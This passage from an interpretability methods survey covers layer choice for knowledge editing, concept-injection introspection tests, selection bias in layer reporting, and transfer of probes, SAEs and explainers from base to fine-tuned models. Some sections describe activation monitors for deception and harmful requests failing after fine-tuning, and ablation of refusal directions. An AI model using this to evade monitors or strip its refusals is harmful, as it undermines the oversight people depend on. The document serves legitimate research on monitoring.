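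Localisation can still help make an edit more thorough. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed that tracing effects on the output was a poor guide. They instead looked for the layers that add facts about a subject to the residual stream. For facts about athletes, these were the layers where the accuracy of a probe for the athlete's sport rose steeply, which can happen well before it peaks. Edits restricted to these layers held up better when the question was changed to multiple choice, and further training was less likely to bring back the old answers.

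In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that editing at one fixed layer per model and dataset usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. They tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The largest gaps were on biographies, where edits to GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 at the best fixed layer, 0.89 at the best layer for each fact and 0.69 at the layer selected by tracing. Good layers were fairly consistent across datasets but differed between models, so researchers should choose them separately for each model.

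Datta and colleagues looked for such layers without trial edits by choosing the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers had the largest dot product. This method mostly beat causal tracing, which beat random choice. Causal tracing therefore gives some information about where to edit, even if it predicts little about individual facts.

The best depth also depends on how success is measured. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing deeper layers can work better than editing early MLPs, but warns that many edits change the answer without changing the knowledge behind it. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to the last three layers with edits to layers chosen by tracing, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. The two did almost equally well on the edited facts themselves,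 succeeding in 94.8% and 95.2% of cases respectively, but edits to the traced layers scored higher on a finer test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9).

### Injecting concepts into different models

Experiments on introspection vary both the depth of an intervention and the version of the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested whether Claude models can report a steering vector in their own activations. The vector for each of 50 words was the model's activation on a prompt about that word minus its average activation on prompts about other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the word as the injected concept.

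Claude Opus 4.1 successfully reported an injected word in about 20% of trials at its best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey notes that after injections in later layers, the model sometimes wrote the injected word before reporting the injection. Such replies fail the test because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

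A second task peaked at a different layer of the same model. Researchers put an unrelated word into Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if they had also injected the word's vector into its earlier activations. This effect was strongest when they injected the vector just past the middle of the network. In both tasks, each vector came from the layer where it was injected, so each peak reflects both how well that layer represents the concept and how later layers process it.

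The differences between model versions depend heavily on false alarms, where a model reports an injection that didn't happen. Base models had them fairly often, and none did better than chance overall. The production models had almost none. Some "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, had many, while others detected injections at rates well above their false-alarm rates. Comparing detection rates alone could have ranked a base model above its production version.

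*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* replicated the main result in open models and compared training stages at a fixed layer. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 points after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The original model's detection rate may therefore be low partly because it tends not to report injections it detects.

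*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a larger replication with 821 concepts. The table shows how much the best depth varies with the model and what counts as success.

| Model | Measure | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reports and names the concept | Not published | About 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Accepts the inserted word | Not published | Just over 50% |
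| Gemma 3 27B | Reports and names the concept | 37 of 62 | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reports an injection | 30 of 94 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | Names the concept | 70 of 94 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Both measures | 30 of 126 | 24% |

In Qwen, reports of an injection peaked when the concept was injected at layer 30, at 53.9% of coherent replies. Correct naming of the concept peaked at layer 70, at only 13.9%. Coherence dropped sharply around that depth, so the layer 70 figure comes from a smaller and more selective set of replies. About three quarters of the wrong names were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content, and may name the right concept mainly because steering makes them talk about it.

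In control trials, Qwen was as likely at many layers to report an injection in *another* model as in itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes" in this kind of prompt. Even at layer 30, at the highest strength, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias does not account for the whole effect at this layer.

Prompt wording can matter as much as depth. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts across layers 26 to 53 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B and reached 75.2% accuracy in one condition. When the prompt included a document favourable to the idea of introspection, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

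## Choosing which layer to report without inflating the result

Each "best layer" in these steering experiments had the highest of many noisy scores, which on average overestimates that layer's true score. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 70% at all 32 layers of a model. With 525 independent test examples, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so measured accuracy will vary across layers by chance, and the highest score will usually come from a layer where the error was favourable. If the errors are roughly normal and independent across layers, the highest score will be on average 2.07 standard errors, or 4.1 percentage points, above the true accuracy. A plot of accuracy by layer will also show a peak, even though the probe works equally well at every layer.

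In practice the errors are correlated. Researchers usually test every layer on the same examples, and the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so an easy set of examples raises all the scores together. If σ is the standard error of each score and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two layers, then

expected excess = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. The shared part of the error moves every layer equally, so it can't affect which layer comes out on top. With a correlation of 0.8, the excess in the example falls from 0.041 to just over 0.018.

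The excess grows slowly with the number of layers, with m(n) rising from 1.63 for 12 layers to 2.07 for 32 and 2.43 for 80. It is largest when all the layers are equally good. If one layer is better than the rest by several standard errors, it will almost always score highest, and its score will be barely inflated.

Claims that a middle layer beats the last one are especially vulnerable to inflation from choosing the layer by test score. If the last layer is among the candidates, the highest test score can't be lower than the last layer's score. In the example with independent errors, the highest-scoring layer will appear to beat the last by 0.041 on average, even though they are equally good.

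### Inflated peaks in models of brain recordings

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much the choice of layer affects the reported score. They tested five public models and one they had built. All six process electroencephalograms (EEG), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, rather than language.

At each stage between input and output, they fitted a probe to the average activation. They then chose a stage either by its score on the test data or by its score on validation data, a separate set of labelled examples reserved for such choices. Either way, the reported score came from the test data. The selection penalty is the difference between the two reported scores:

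penalty = highest test score at any stage − test score at the stage with the highest validation score

They calculated it on three benchmarks, one for detecting Alzheimer's disease and two for identifying which movement a person is imagining. With six models, each in a trained and an untrained version, this gave 36 combinations.

The average penalty was 0.034, and the largest was 0.191. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an earlier stage beat the output stage only because it was chosen using the test data. For the LuMamba model on the Alzheimer's benchmark, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 combinations, the advantage of an earlier stage remained.

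Validation data can pick a poor stage, so the penalty can reflect poor selection as well as inflation. The penalty averaged 0.075 on the Alzheimer's benchmark, against 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two. The Alzheimer's test set had only 159 five-second windows from four people, and windows from the same person are far from independent. Its validation set was about as small. In two runs with another model, LUNA, nearly tied validation scores led to different stages being selected, and the measured benefit of training was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Much of the 0.034 average penalty therefore comes from one small dataset, where it is hard to separate the effect of chance high test scores from that of poor stage selection.

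Each trained model was also compared with an untrained twin, a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, to show whether a layer's advantage came from training. The largest advantage to survive validation was in the study's own model, on one of the imagined-movement benchmarks. An early stage reached an AUROC of 0.709, 0.202 above the output stage. In the untrained twin, the early stage also led, by 0.183, so the advantage was real but came mostly from the architecture. By the study's figures, 5 of the 11 surviving advantages were in untrained networks.

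However, two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a small gap between a trained model and a single twin may reflect only the choice of initialisation.

### When the choice hardly matters

Sadeghi and Becker got very different results with language models. They fixed the layer in advance at about 44% of depth, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They later tested ten depths for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question. In all nine combinations of model and concept, the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.006 of the best layer's.

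The choice of layer made little difference from three-eighths of depth onwards, partly because no curve varied by more than 0.04 over that range. The test sets also had 1,000 to 4,000 examples, which kept the standard errors near 0.005. Reporting the best of ten equally good layers would then inflate the result by less than 0.01, even if the errors were independent. The choice did matter near the input, where Gemma's AUROC for unanswerable questions was only 0.650 at one-eighth of depth, compared with 0.937 at the halfway point.

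A flat probe curve also says little about other methods. Between layers 21 and 27 of Gemma, the AUROC for truthfulness fell only from 0.968 to 0.964, but the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.561 to 0.046. (Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect separately at each layer, so the two steering figures are not strictly comparable.)

Other studies of language models fall between these cases. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for properties of words such as their last letter, with 800 examples per task. Accuracy at the best layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than at layers chosen on held-out data, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose layers on validation data and then measured them on a test split. The test score was lower than the validation score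 in 9 of 12 models, as expected after selection, and the average difference was 4.3% of the score.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the choice of layer made almost no difference on an easy task, where the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT. On a harder task, the best layer was often layer 1 or 2 and scored 0.9 to 6.0 points higher than the last layer.

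A researcher can usually tell which case applies by comparing the standard error with the spread of scores across layers. When the curve is flat, any layer on the plateau will give about the same result if the test set is large and varied, but if the test set is small or clustered, the highest score is inflated and the layer where it occurs is close to random. When the layers differ by much more than the noise, the choice of layer matters a great deal, but picking the highest-scoring one adds little bias.

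### Choosing and reporting a layer

Fixing the layer before looking at any test scores removes the bias completely. Earlier studies can suggest a suitable depth. The chosen layer may not be the best one, so the result may understate what the method can do, but it won't be inflated by selecting a layer that scored well by chance.

Researchers can instead choose the layer on separate data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used five-fold cross-validation on the training data, scoring each fifth of the data with a probe fitted on the other four fifths. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations.

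They suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect at later layers, but the AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. A rule that chose the latest of these nearly tied layers would have picked layer 20 for deception too. Their rule gives a fair test score, but the layer it chooses is weak evidence of where the model represents deception.

Cross-validation can also leak information if the same folds are used both to choose the layer and to test it. Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for each test fold from the scores on the other folds, but they acknowledge that the probes that produced those scores had been trained partly on the test fold. A fully nested procedure chooses the layer using only the training data and uses the test fold only afterwards.

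Validation data that differ from the test data can point to the wrong layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard procedure selected unusually early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 4 and 5, for two of the probes. The main results instead used layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play data, and an appendix gives the early-layer scores. For the first probe, layer 22 did much better than layer 4 on one measure (0.862 against 0.645) and much worse on another (0.170 against 0.520). Reporting both layers was right because neither was clearly better.

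A fair comparison between two models tests the same number of layers in each. If a researcher tests every layer of a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model and reports each model's highest test score, the deeper model gains about 0.007 from having more layers tested, assuming independent errors with a standard error of 0.02. Choosing the layer on validation data removes this inflation, but the deeper model still has more chances of including a good layer. Acharya and colleagues therefore probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. Testing every fourth layer would still have given deeper models more candidates.

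The budget includes settings such as steering strength and the number of seeds, and it should be fair to all the methods compared. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers with a mean-difference probe and then evaluated logistic-regression probes at the same layers. They describe this as a mild bias towards the mean difference.

Papers should report the full curve of accuracy across layers alongside the chosen layer's score, because a single number can combine different effects. Acharya and colleagues asked models for a word's last letter and probed the position where the answer would begin. Accuracy had an early bump at about 10% of depth, which was similar in models of every size, then rose again past the halfway point, much more in bigger models. The best layer could therefore be in the early bump for a small model and in the late rise for a large one.

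With a full curve, researchers can also compare methods without relying on a single layer. *The Reference Matters* (2026), which studies how to predict a network's properties from its weights, compared two methods across the central 70% of layers. One method did better at every layer in this range for three collections of image models, and at 82.7% of them for a fourth. Neighbouring layers are not independent tests, so these percentages don't measure statistical certainty, but they do show that the method's advantage wasn't limited to one favourable layer.

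Finally, the report should state the selection rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes models for upcoming events in a story, is a good example. It averages the validation score equally over the prediction distances for which every layer has a valid probe, selects the layer with the highest average, and breaks ties by choosing the earlier layer. It also specifies that layer numbers start at one and exclude the input embedding. Such details prevent mistakes like the one reported in *The Reference Matters*, where an earlier paper numbered layers by the alphabetical order of names in a file, which puts 10 before 2, instead of the order in which the network computes them.

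Testing the chosen layer on data not used to choose it gives a fair estimate for that layer, but does not show whether a difference between two models is larger than the noise. Determining that may also require correcting for multiple tests.

### Aligning layers between models of different length

Comparing two models layer by layer requires a rule for which layers correspond. The simplest rule uses the same index, so layer 12 corresponds to layer 12. Matching by relative depth instead gives

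layer in model B = layer in model A × (layers in B / layers in A)

rounded to a whole number. Layer 12 of a 32-layer model then corresponds to layer 30 of an 80-layer one. A functional match ignores position and looks for layers that do the same thing.

The main evidence for relative depth comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models and recorded each layer's activation at the last token. For each text, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations at that layer, then counted how many were also on that text's list from a layer of another model. Two random lists would share about 0.05 texts on average.

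For one article about climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten texts, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed more on average than other layers did.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It fitted a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well the smaller model's activations predicted the larger one's. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. This test covered only one model family.

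But relative depth is only an approximation. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma, which matched so closely on the climbing article, are at 31% and 48% of depth. Wolfram and Schein also found that roughly the first 15 to 20 layers tend to correspond one-to-one, even in models with very different numbers of layers. When they compared Mistral 7B, with 32 layers, to Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, most of the stretching needed to align the two occurred in the middle layers. Relative depth would match layer 8 of Mistral with layer 20 of Llama 70B, but Llama 70B's layer 8 is probably the better match. The later layers resembled one another so much that their exact alignment mattered less. The pattern also depended on the text, and was much weaker when one model was given English books and the other was given German translations.

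Similar activations also don't guarantee that a particular component will be in the same layer. In Trott's nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the heads that attend to the preceding token tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. The model has six layers, so a one-layer difference is 17% of its depth.

Matching layers by function can allow for such shifts. For each layer of one model, a researcher can choose the layer of the other model whose activations on a reference set of texts are most similar. The researcher can also align the models at a landmark, such as the first layer where a probe reaches 90% of its highest accuracy. The data used for matching should be separate from the data used for the comparison, or the search for a match will introduce selection bias. Layers matched for their similarity also can't be used as evidence that the two models are similar.

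Acharya and colleagues' results show how much a landmark might move with model size. They probed for a word's most frequent letter, with three worked examples in the prompt. The late rise in probe accuracy first exceeded what a probe could read from the word itself at a median of 77% of depth in the eight smaller models and 59% in the eight larger ones. They treat this as exploratory because the shift was statistically significant in only one of four tests. If the shift is real, a comparison at 65% of depth would fall after that point in a typical large model and before it in a typical small one. The large models would then look better partly because the information becomes readable earlier, even if the small models catch up by the last layer.

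## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version requires no layer alignment, but it is harder to choose which tool to use on the fine-tuned version. Suppose a probe for some property scores 90% on a base model and 72% on the chat version. The chat version may represent the property less clearly, or just as clearly but along a slightly different direction that the probe doesn't capture.

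Researchers can apply a tool fitted on the base model to the fine-tuned version unchanged, fit a new tool on each model, or transfer the base model's tool using a learned map between the two models' activations.

Reusing the base model's tool on the variant needs no new labels, and a high score is good evidence that the variant still represents the property along roughly the same direction. A low score could have either of the explanations above. Fitting a new tool on each model treats both models equally, but two probes can score equally well while using different directions, so equal scores don't show that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged. Unequal scores may only mean that one fit is worse. A map is a regression that predicts the variant's activations from the base model's on the same text. It corrects for a general shift between the models, but if a tool transferred through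 the map fails, the map may be at fault.

### The two-by-two table

Fitting a tool on each model and applying each tool to both models gives four scores. S(t, m) is the score of a tool fitted on model t and applied to model m, where B is the base model and V is the variant. The accuracies below are invented.

| What happened | S(B, B) | S(B, V) | S(V, B) | S(V, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction moved | 90 | 72 | 74 | 89 |
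| The variant has less signal | 90 | 72 | 88 | 73 |
| The variant's tool fits badly | 90 | 88 | 73 | 73 |
| The direction moved and the variant's tool fits badly | 90 | 72 | 60 | 73 |

If a researcher only reuses the base model's tool, the score falls from 90 to 72 whether the direction moved or the signal weakened. Only fitting a new tool on each model gives 90 and 73 whether the signal weakened or the new tool is poor. The second and fourth rows differ only in S(V, B), the score of the variant's tool on the base model, so the other three scores cannot tell them apart. This makes the test useful even though nobody needs that combination in practice.

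Three averages summarise the table:

model effect = ½[S(B, V) + S(V, V)] − ½[S(B, B) + S(V, B)]

tool effect = ½[S(V, B) + S(V, V)] − ½[S(B, B) + S(B, V)]

mismatch cost = ½[S(B, B) + S(V, V)] − ½[S(B, V) + S(V, B)]

When only the direction has moved, the mismatch cost is 16.5 points and the model and tool effects are close to zero. When the variant has less signal, the model effect is −16.5. When the variant's tool fits badly, the tool effect is −16. In the last row, the tool effect is −14.5 and the mismatch cost is 15.5.

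Real tables will be less tidy, and scores near 100% or near chance compress all three averages. A negative model effect applies only to this kind of tool at this layer and token position. Fine-tuning may have moved the information a few layers along, so the table is worth repeating at neighbouring layers.

### What to hold equal

The table is informative only if everything except the models' weights is held constant. The input text is the easiest thing to get wrong. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) measured its effect using SAEs trained on base models. When the base model processed chat logs instead of pretraining text, the variance that the SAE left unexplained rose by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model, on the same logs, added only 2–3%. Anyone who tested the base model on web text and the chat model on conversations would have wrongly attributed the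 whole increase to fine-tuning. Both models should therefore process the same fixed texts, preferably a set of documents and a set of conversations, because either kind alone may suit one model better.

The chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, poses a similar problem. A base model may never have learned what the template means, while a chat model may not behave like an assistant without it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) left the template out so that all models received identical tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests the chat model in a format its users never encounter. Testing with and without the template shows whether the result depends on it.

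Templates also change the last token, which many tools read. Galichin and colleagues looked for SAE features that respond more to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. They read the chat model at the final token of its template and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Only five of the top 64 features were the same in both models. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference, since chat models learn to refuse harmful instructions, but the different format and position may also contribute.

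If fine-tuning changes the size of the activations, the same probe threshold or steering strength no longer has the same effect in both models. Rescaling every activation to unit length removes the size difference but can break a tool. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) removed a refusal direction from Phi-3-mini, a small chat model. The model still refused 13% of harmful prompts when the direction was computed from raw activations, and 81% when it was computed from unit-length activations. Researchers should therefore check that each model's own tool works under the chosen scaling before using it as a reference.

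Tuning effort includes the amount of training data, the number of layers tried and the search over settings. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs on 2 billion tokens and their chat SAEs on only 0.5 billion. The chat SAEs still reconstructed the chat models better than the base SAEs did, so the ranking holds, though the gap would probably have been larger with equal training.

The models may also differ in their skill at the task. Base models do not refuse reliably, so a tool that detects upcoming refusals has little to detect in them, and Armstrong and colleagues left refusal out of their base-model tests for this reason. It helps to report each model's accuracy on the task beside the tool's score, and to repeat the comparison on the items that both models get right. Those items will be easier than average, so results on the full set still matter.

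### Probes after fine-tuning

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The requests came from XSTest, a set of prompts in which both classes use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat variant of its base model and to a reasoning variant fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1.

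Fine-tuning rotated the direction between the two class averages by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Such a large rotation can do so little harm because a probe measures only the part of an activation along its own direction. If the classes differ along a direction 30° from the probe's, the probe still measures cos 30°, or 87%, of the gap. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82–86% of the class separation, but the probes kept 88–98%. When the classes are far apart, losing some separation hardly affects how well the probe ranks them. If the separation (d′) falls by 12%, from 3 to 2.64, AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.969, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

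Part of this stability may come from the prompts' wording. A classifier given only the text scored 0.15 to 0.20 lower than the probes on XSTest, but on the second set the gap was as small as 0.03 for one model. On that second set, the probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The wording is the same for every model, so a probe that partly detects alarming words would transfer well even if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents harm.

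In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reports much less stable probes. Duan trained probes at six layers of two chat models, updated the models, and tested the probes again. Some updates used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Others used QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
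|---|---|
| Quantisation only | 1–3% |
| LoRA | 43% |
| QLoRA | 54% |

Quantisation had little effect on probe accuracy at any depth. LoRA lowered accuracy at most layers, and QLoRA lowered it most in the middle layers. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the loss came mainly from a shift in the signal's direction rather than the signal disappearing. In a follow-up test, realigning the updated activations with the originals, without using labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

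The percentages look more precise than they are. The 720 LoRA tests come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with four kinds of probe, six layers and five probe seeds. The 240 QLoRA tests come from only two fine-tuned models.

The choice of property explains some of the disagreement with Tsatsos. Duan's probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for the probes trained on XSTest. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that XSTest probes became unreliable after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation. (Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts reduced the problem.) Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens and chose the layer by cross-validation, while Duan read the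 final token at fixed layers. A reused probe therefore has to be tested for each property and each variant.

### SAEs after fine-tuning

Early results for SAEs were encouraging. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment on Mistral 7B in which an SAE trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B, however, reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

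Loss recovered can hide differences between SAEs, because zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage that almost any decent SAE scores close to 100%. Galichin and colleagues instead measured unexplained variance in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On the chat models, SAEs trained on the base models did about 9% worse by this measure than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The base SAEs remained usable at all three depths tested, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. The Qwen models showed almost no drop, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations.

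Transfer may still fail close to the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that writes by filling in masked tokens. SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model had nearly the same effect on the instruction-tuned model's loss, except at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. Galichin and colleagues only tested layers up to about 75% of the model's depth, so they would not have seen such a failure.

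An average over all text can also hide a failure on the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base SAEs and SAEs further trained on chat data gave a Gemma chat model similar losses. But the chat SAEs reconstructed its refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, against 0.86 for the base SAEs. The base SAEs therefore missed about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the chat SAEs about 4%. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training and worked in both models, whereas the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly. Tools built on a base model are thus most likely to fail on behaviours that the base model didn't have.

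Feature descriptions written for the base model also may not apply to the fine-tuned model, even when the SAE reconstructs its activations well. Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens on which a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations (cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The SAE still had features that fit the chat model's activations, but different ones fired. A researcher who reuses a base SAE should therefore score its feature descriptions again on the fine-tuned model. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both models, are designed to find such differences.

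### Carrying a tool through a learned map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, showed that a linear map plus a constant can carry SAE weights between models of different sizes. Armstrong and colleagues investigated which text one should use to fit such a map. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations on the same prompts, after subtracting the averages, their map is the ridge regression

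W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where λ penalises large weights. A direction δ from the source model becomes δW in the target. The target model runs only on unlabelled prompts, and the labels all come from the source.

They transferred two tools between four base models and a set of instruction-tuned ones. The first is a direction that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect, tested on ARC's science questions and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The second is a probe for the sentiment of film reviews. They fitted one map between models on 5,400 ordinary questions and another on the same questions plus unlabelled text of the kind the tool is applied to. Recovery is measured relative to the target model's own tool. The table shows averages for base models paired with their own instruction-tuned versions.

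| Tool | Base to instruct, general text | Base to instruct, relevant text added | Instruct to base, general text | Instruct to base, relevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 44% | 80% | 34% | 92% |
| TruthfulQA | 85% | 99% | 98% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 90% | 101% | 107% | 97% |

Across all pairings that involved a base model, including those between unrelated models, maps with relevant text recovered 93–101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61–92% for ARC. With general text alone, the ARC averages ranged from −63% to 44%, so some carried tools did worse than the model without any tool. General text was usually worse for the other two tools too, but it did better for sentiment in one column of the table. These figures come from one seed and at most four pairs per table entry, so gaps of a few points mean little.

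The formula shows why the choice of fitting text matters. Along each principal direction of the source activations, the regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of δ's component, where s is the amount of variation in that direction (the eigenvalue of XᵀX). It keeps 91% when s is ten times λ and 9% when s is a tenth of λ. If the activations don't vary along a direction in the fitting text, the regression loses that component entirely, even if both models represent the direction in exactly corresponding ways.

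The fitting text has to contain examples of the distinction that the tool makes, and sharing a topic is not enough. For example, the general text already included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers, while the tool reads a question followed by an answer.

Armstrong and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate a coverage score, the length of δ after this shrinkage divided by its original length. When they carried refusal directions between instruction-tuned models, recovery averaged 99% for scores of at least 0.95 and 4% for scores below 0.8. Calculating the score requires no labels from the target, so a researcher can check the map before interpreting a failure. Without this check, a researcher could take the 44% for ARC as evidence that instruction tuning had reorganised how the model represents correct answers.

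When comparing two versions of the same model, it makes sense to test the tool without the map as well. If the tool already works, the map adds little. If it works only with the map, fine-tuning has shifted the activations but preserved the distinction the tool detects.

### Trained explainers on two models

Trained explainers make the choice harder because each explainer is built from a language model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) always used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as the target. They fine-tuned several models to describe SAE features from its residual stream, then tested these explainers on new features, whole activations and differences between pairs of activations. A judge model rated how well the descriptions of SAE features matched reference descriptions. The other scores are correlations between predicted and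 actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer built from | Judge, SAE features | Correlation, SAE features | Correlation, whole activations | Correlation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

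Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations better than its Instruct version did on all three correlations, by 2.1 to 2.8 points, though the judge found no significant difference. Li and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But Llama 3 8B, a separate earlier release, did about as well, so the explainer need not be the same model as the target. Performance seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are. Results from the much larger 70B model support this. It scored only 12.6 on whole activations, but 33.8 after the researchers fitted a projection to align its activations with the target's.

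Using one explainer, built from the base model, on both the base model and its chat version therefore gives the base model an advantage. This advantage is probably larger than the 2 to 3 points above, because Li and colleagues trained every explainer on the target's features, whereas a reused explainer has not been trained on the chat version's activations. We should therefore expect a small drop on the chat version even if its activations are just as informative.

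Training a separate explainer for each model can make results worse. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment with secret words, it lowered the success rate from 94% to 35%. Explainers trained on copies of the model with a *different* secret word succeeded in 71% of cases. Training on any of these fine-tuned copies therefore lowered the success rate by about 23 points, and training on a copy with the same secret word lowered it by another 36.

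The failure depended on which secret word the explainer was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an explainer trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the reverse held for an explainer trained on "moon". A plausible reason is that the explainer learned to ignore the secret word because it was present in all the activations during training but was never the answer to a training question. When the researchers removed the explainer's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the explainer gave the secret word a higher probability again.

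This evidence comes from one model and five words, and the differences were smaller when the models had learned to refuse direct questions about the secret. Still, it means that S(V, V) is not a safe upper limit for trained explainers, although it usually is for probes. A low S(V, V) may come from a blind spot. Explainers trained on other variants can reveal such a blind spot, as they did here, and so can a linear probe.

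### Why one variant is too few

Researchers often test interpretability methods on variants they have trained to show an odd behaviour, because they then know what the method should find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much the results depend on how the variant was trained. They made 61 variants of two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

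The researchers used training methods that included fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on invented documents, and preference training, each with and without unrelated text mixed in. For a more realistic version, they altered part of the data in OLMo's original preference training and reran that stage. They adjusted the training so that variants with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the realistic version. Otherwise, an interpretability method might do better on one variant because the behaviour was stronger there.

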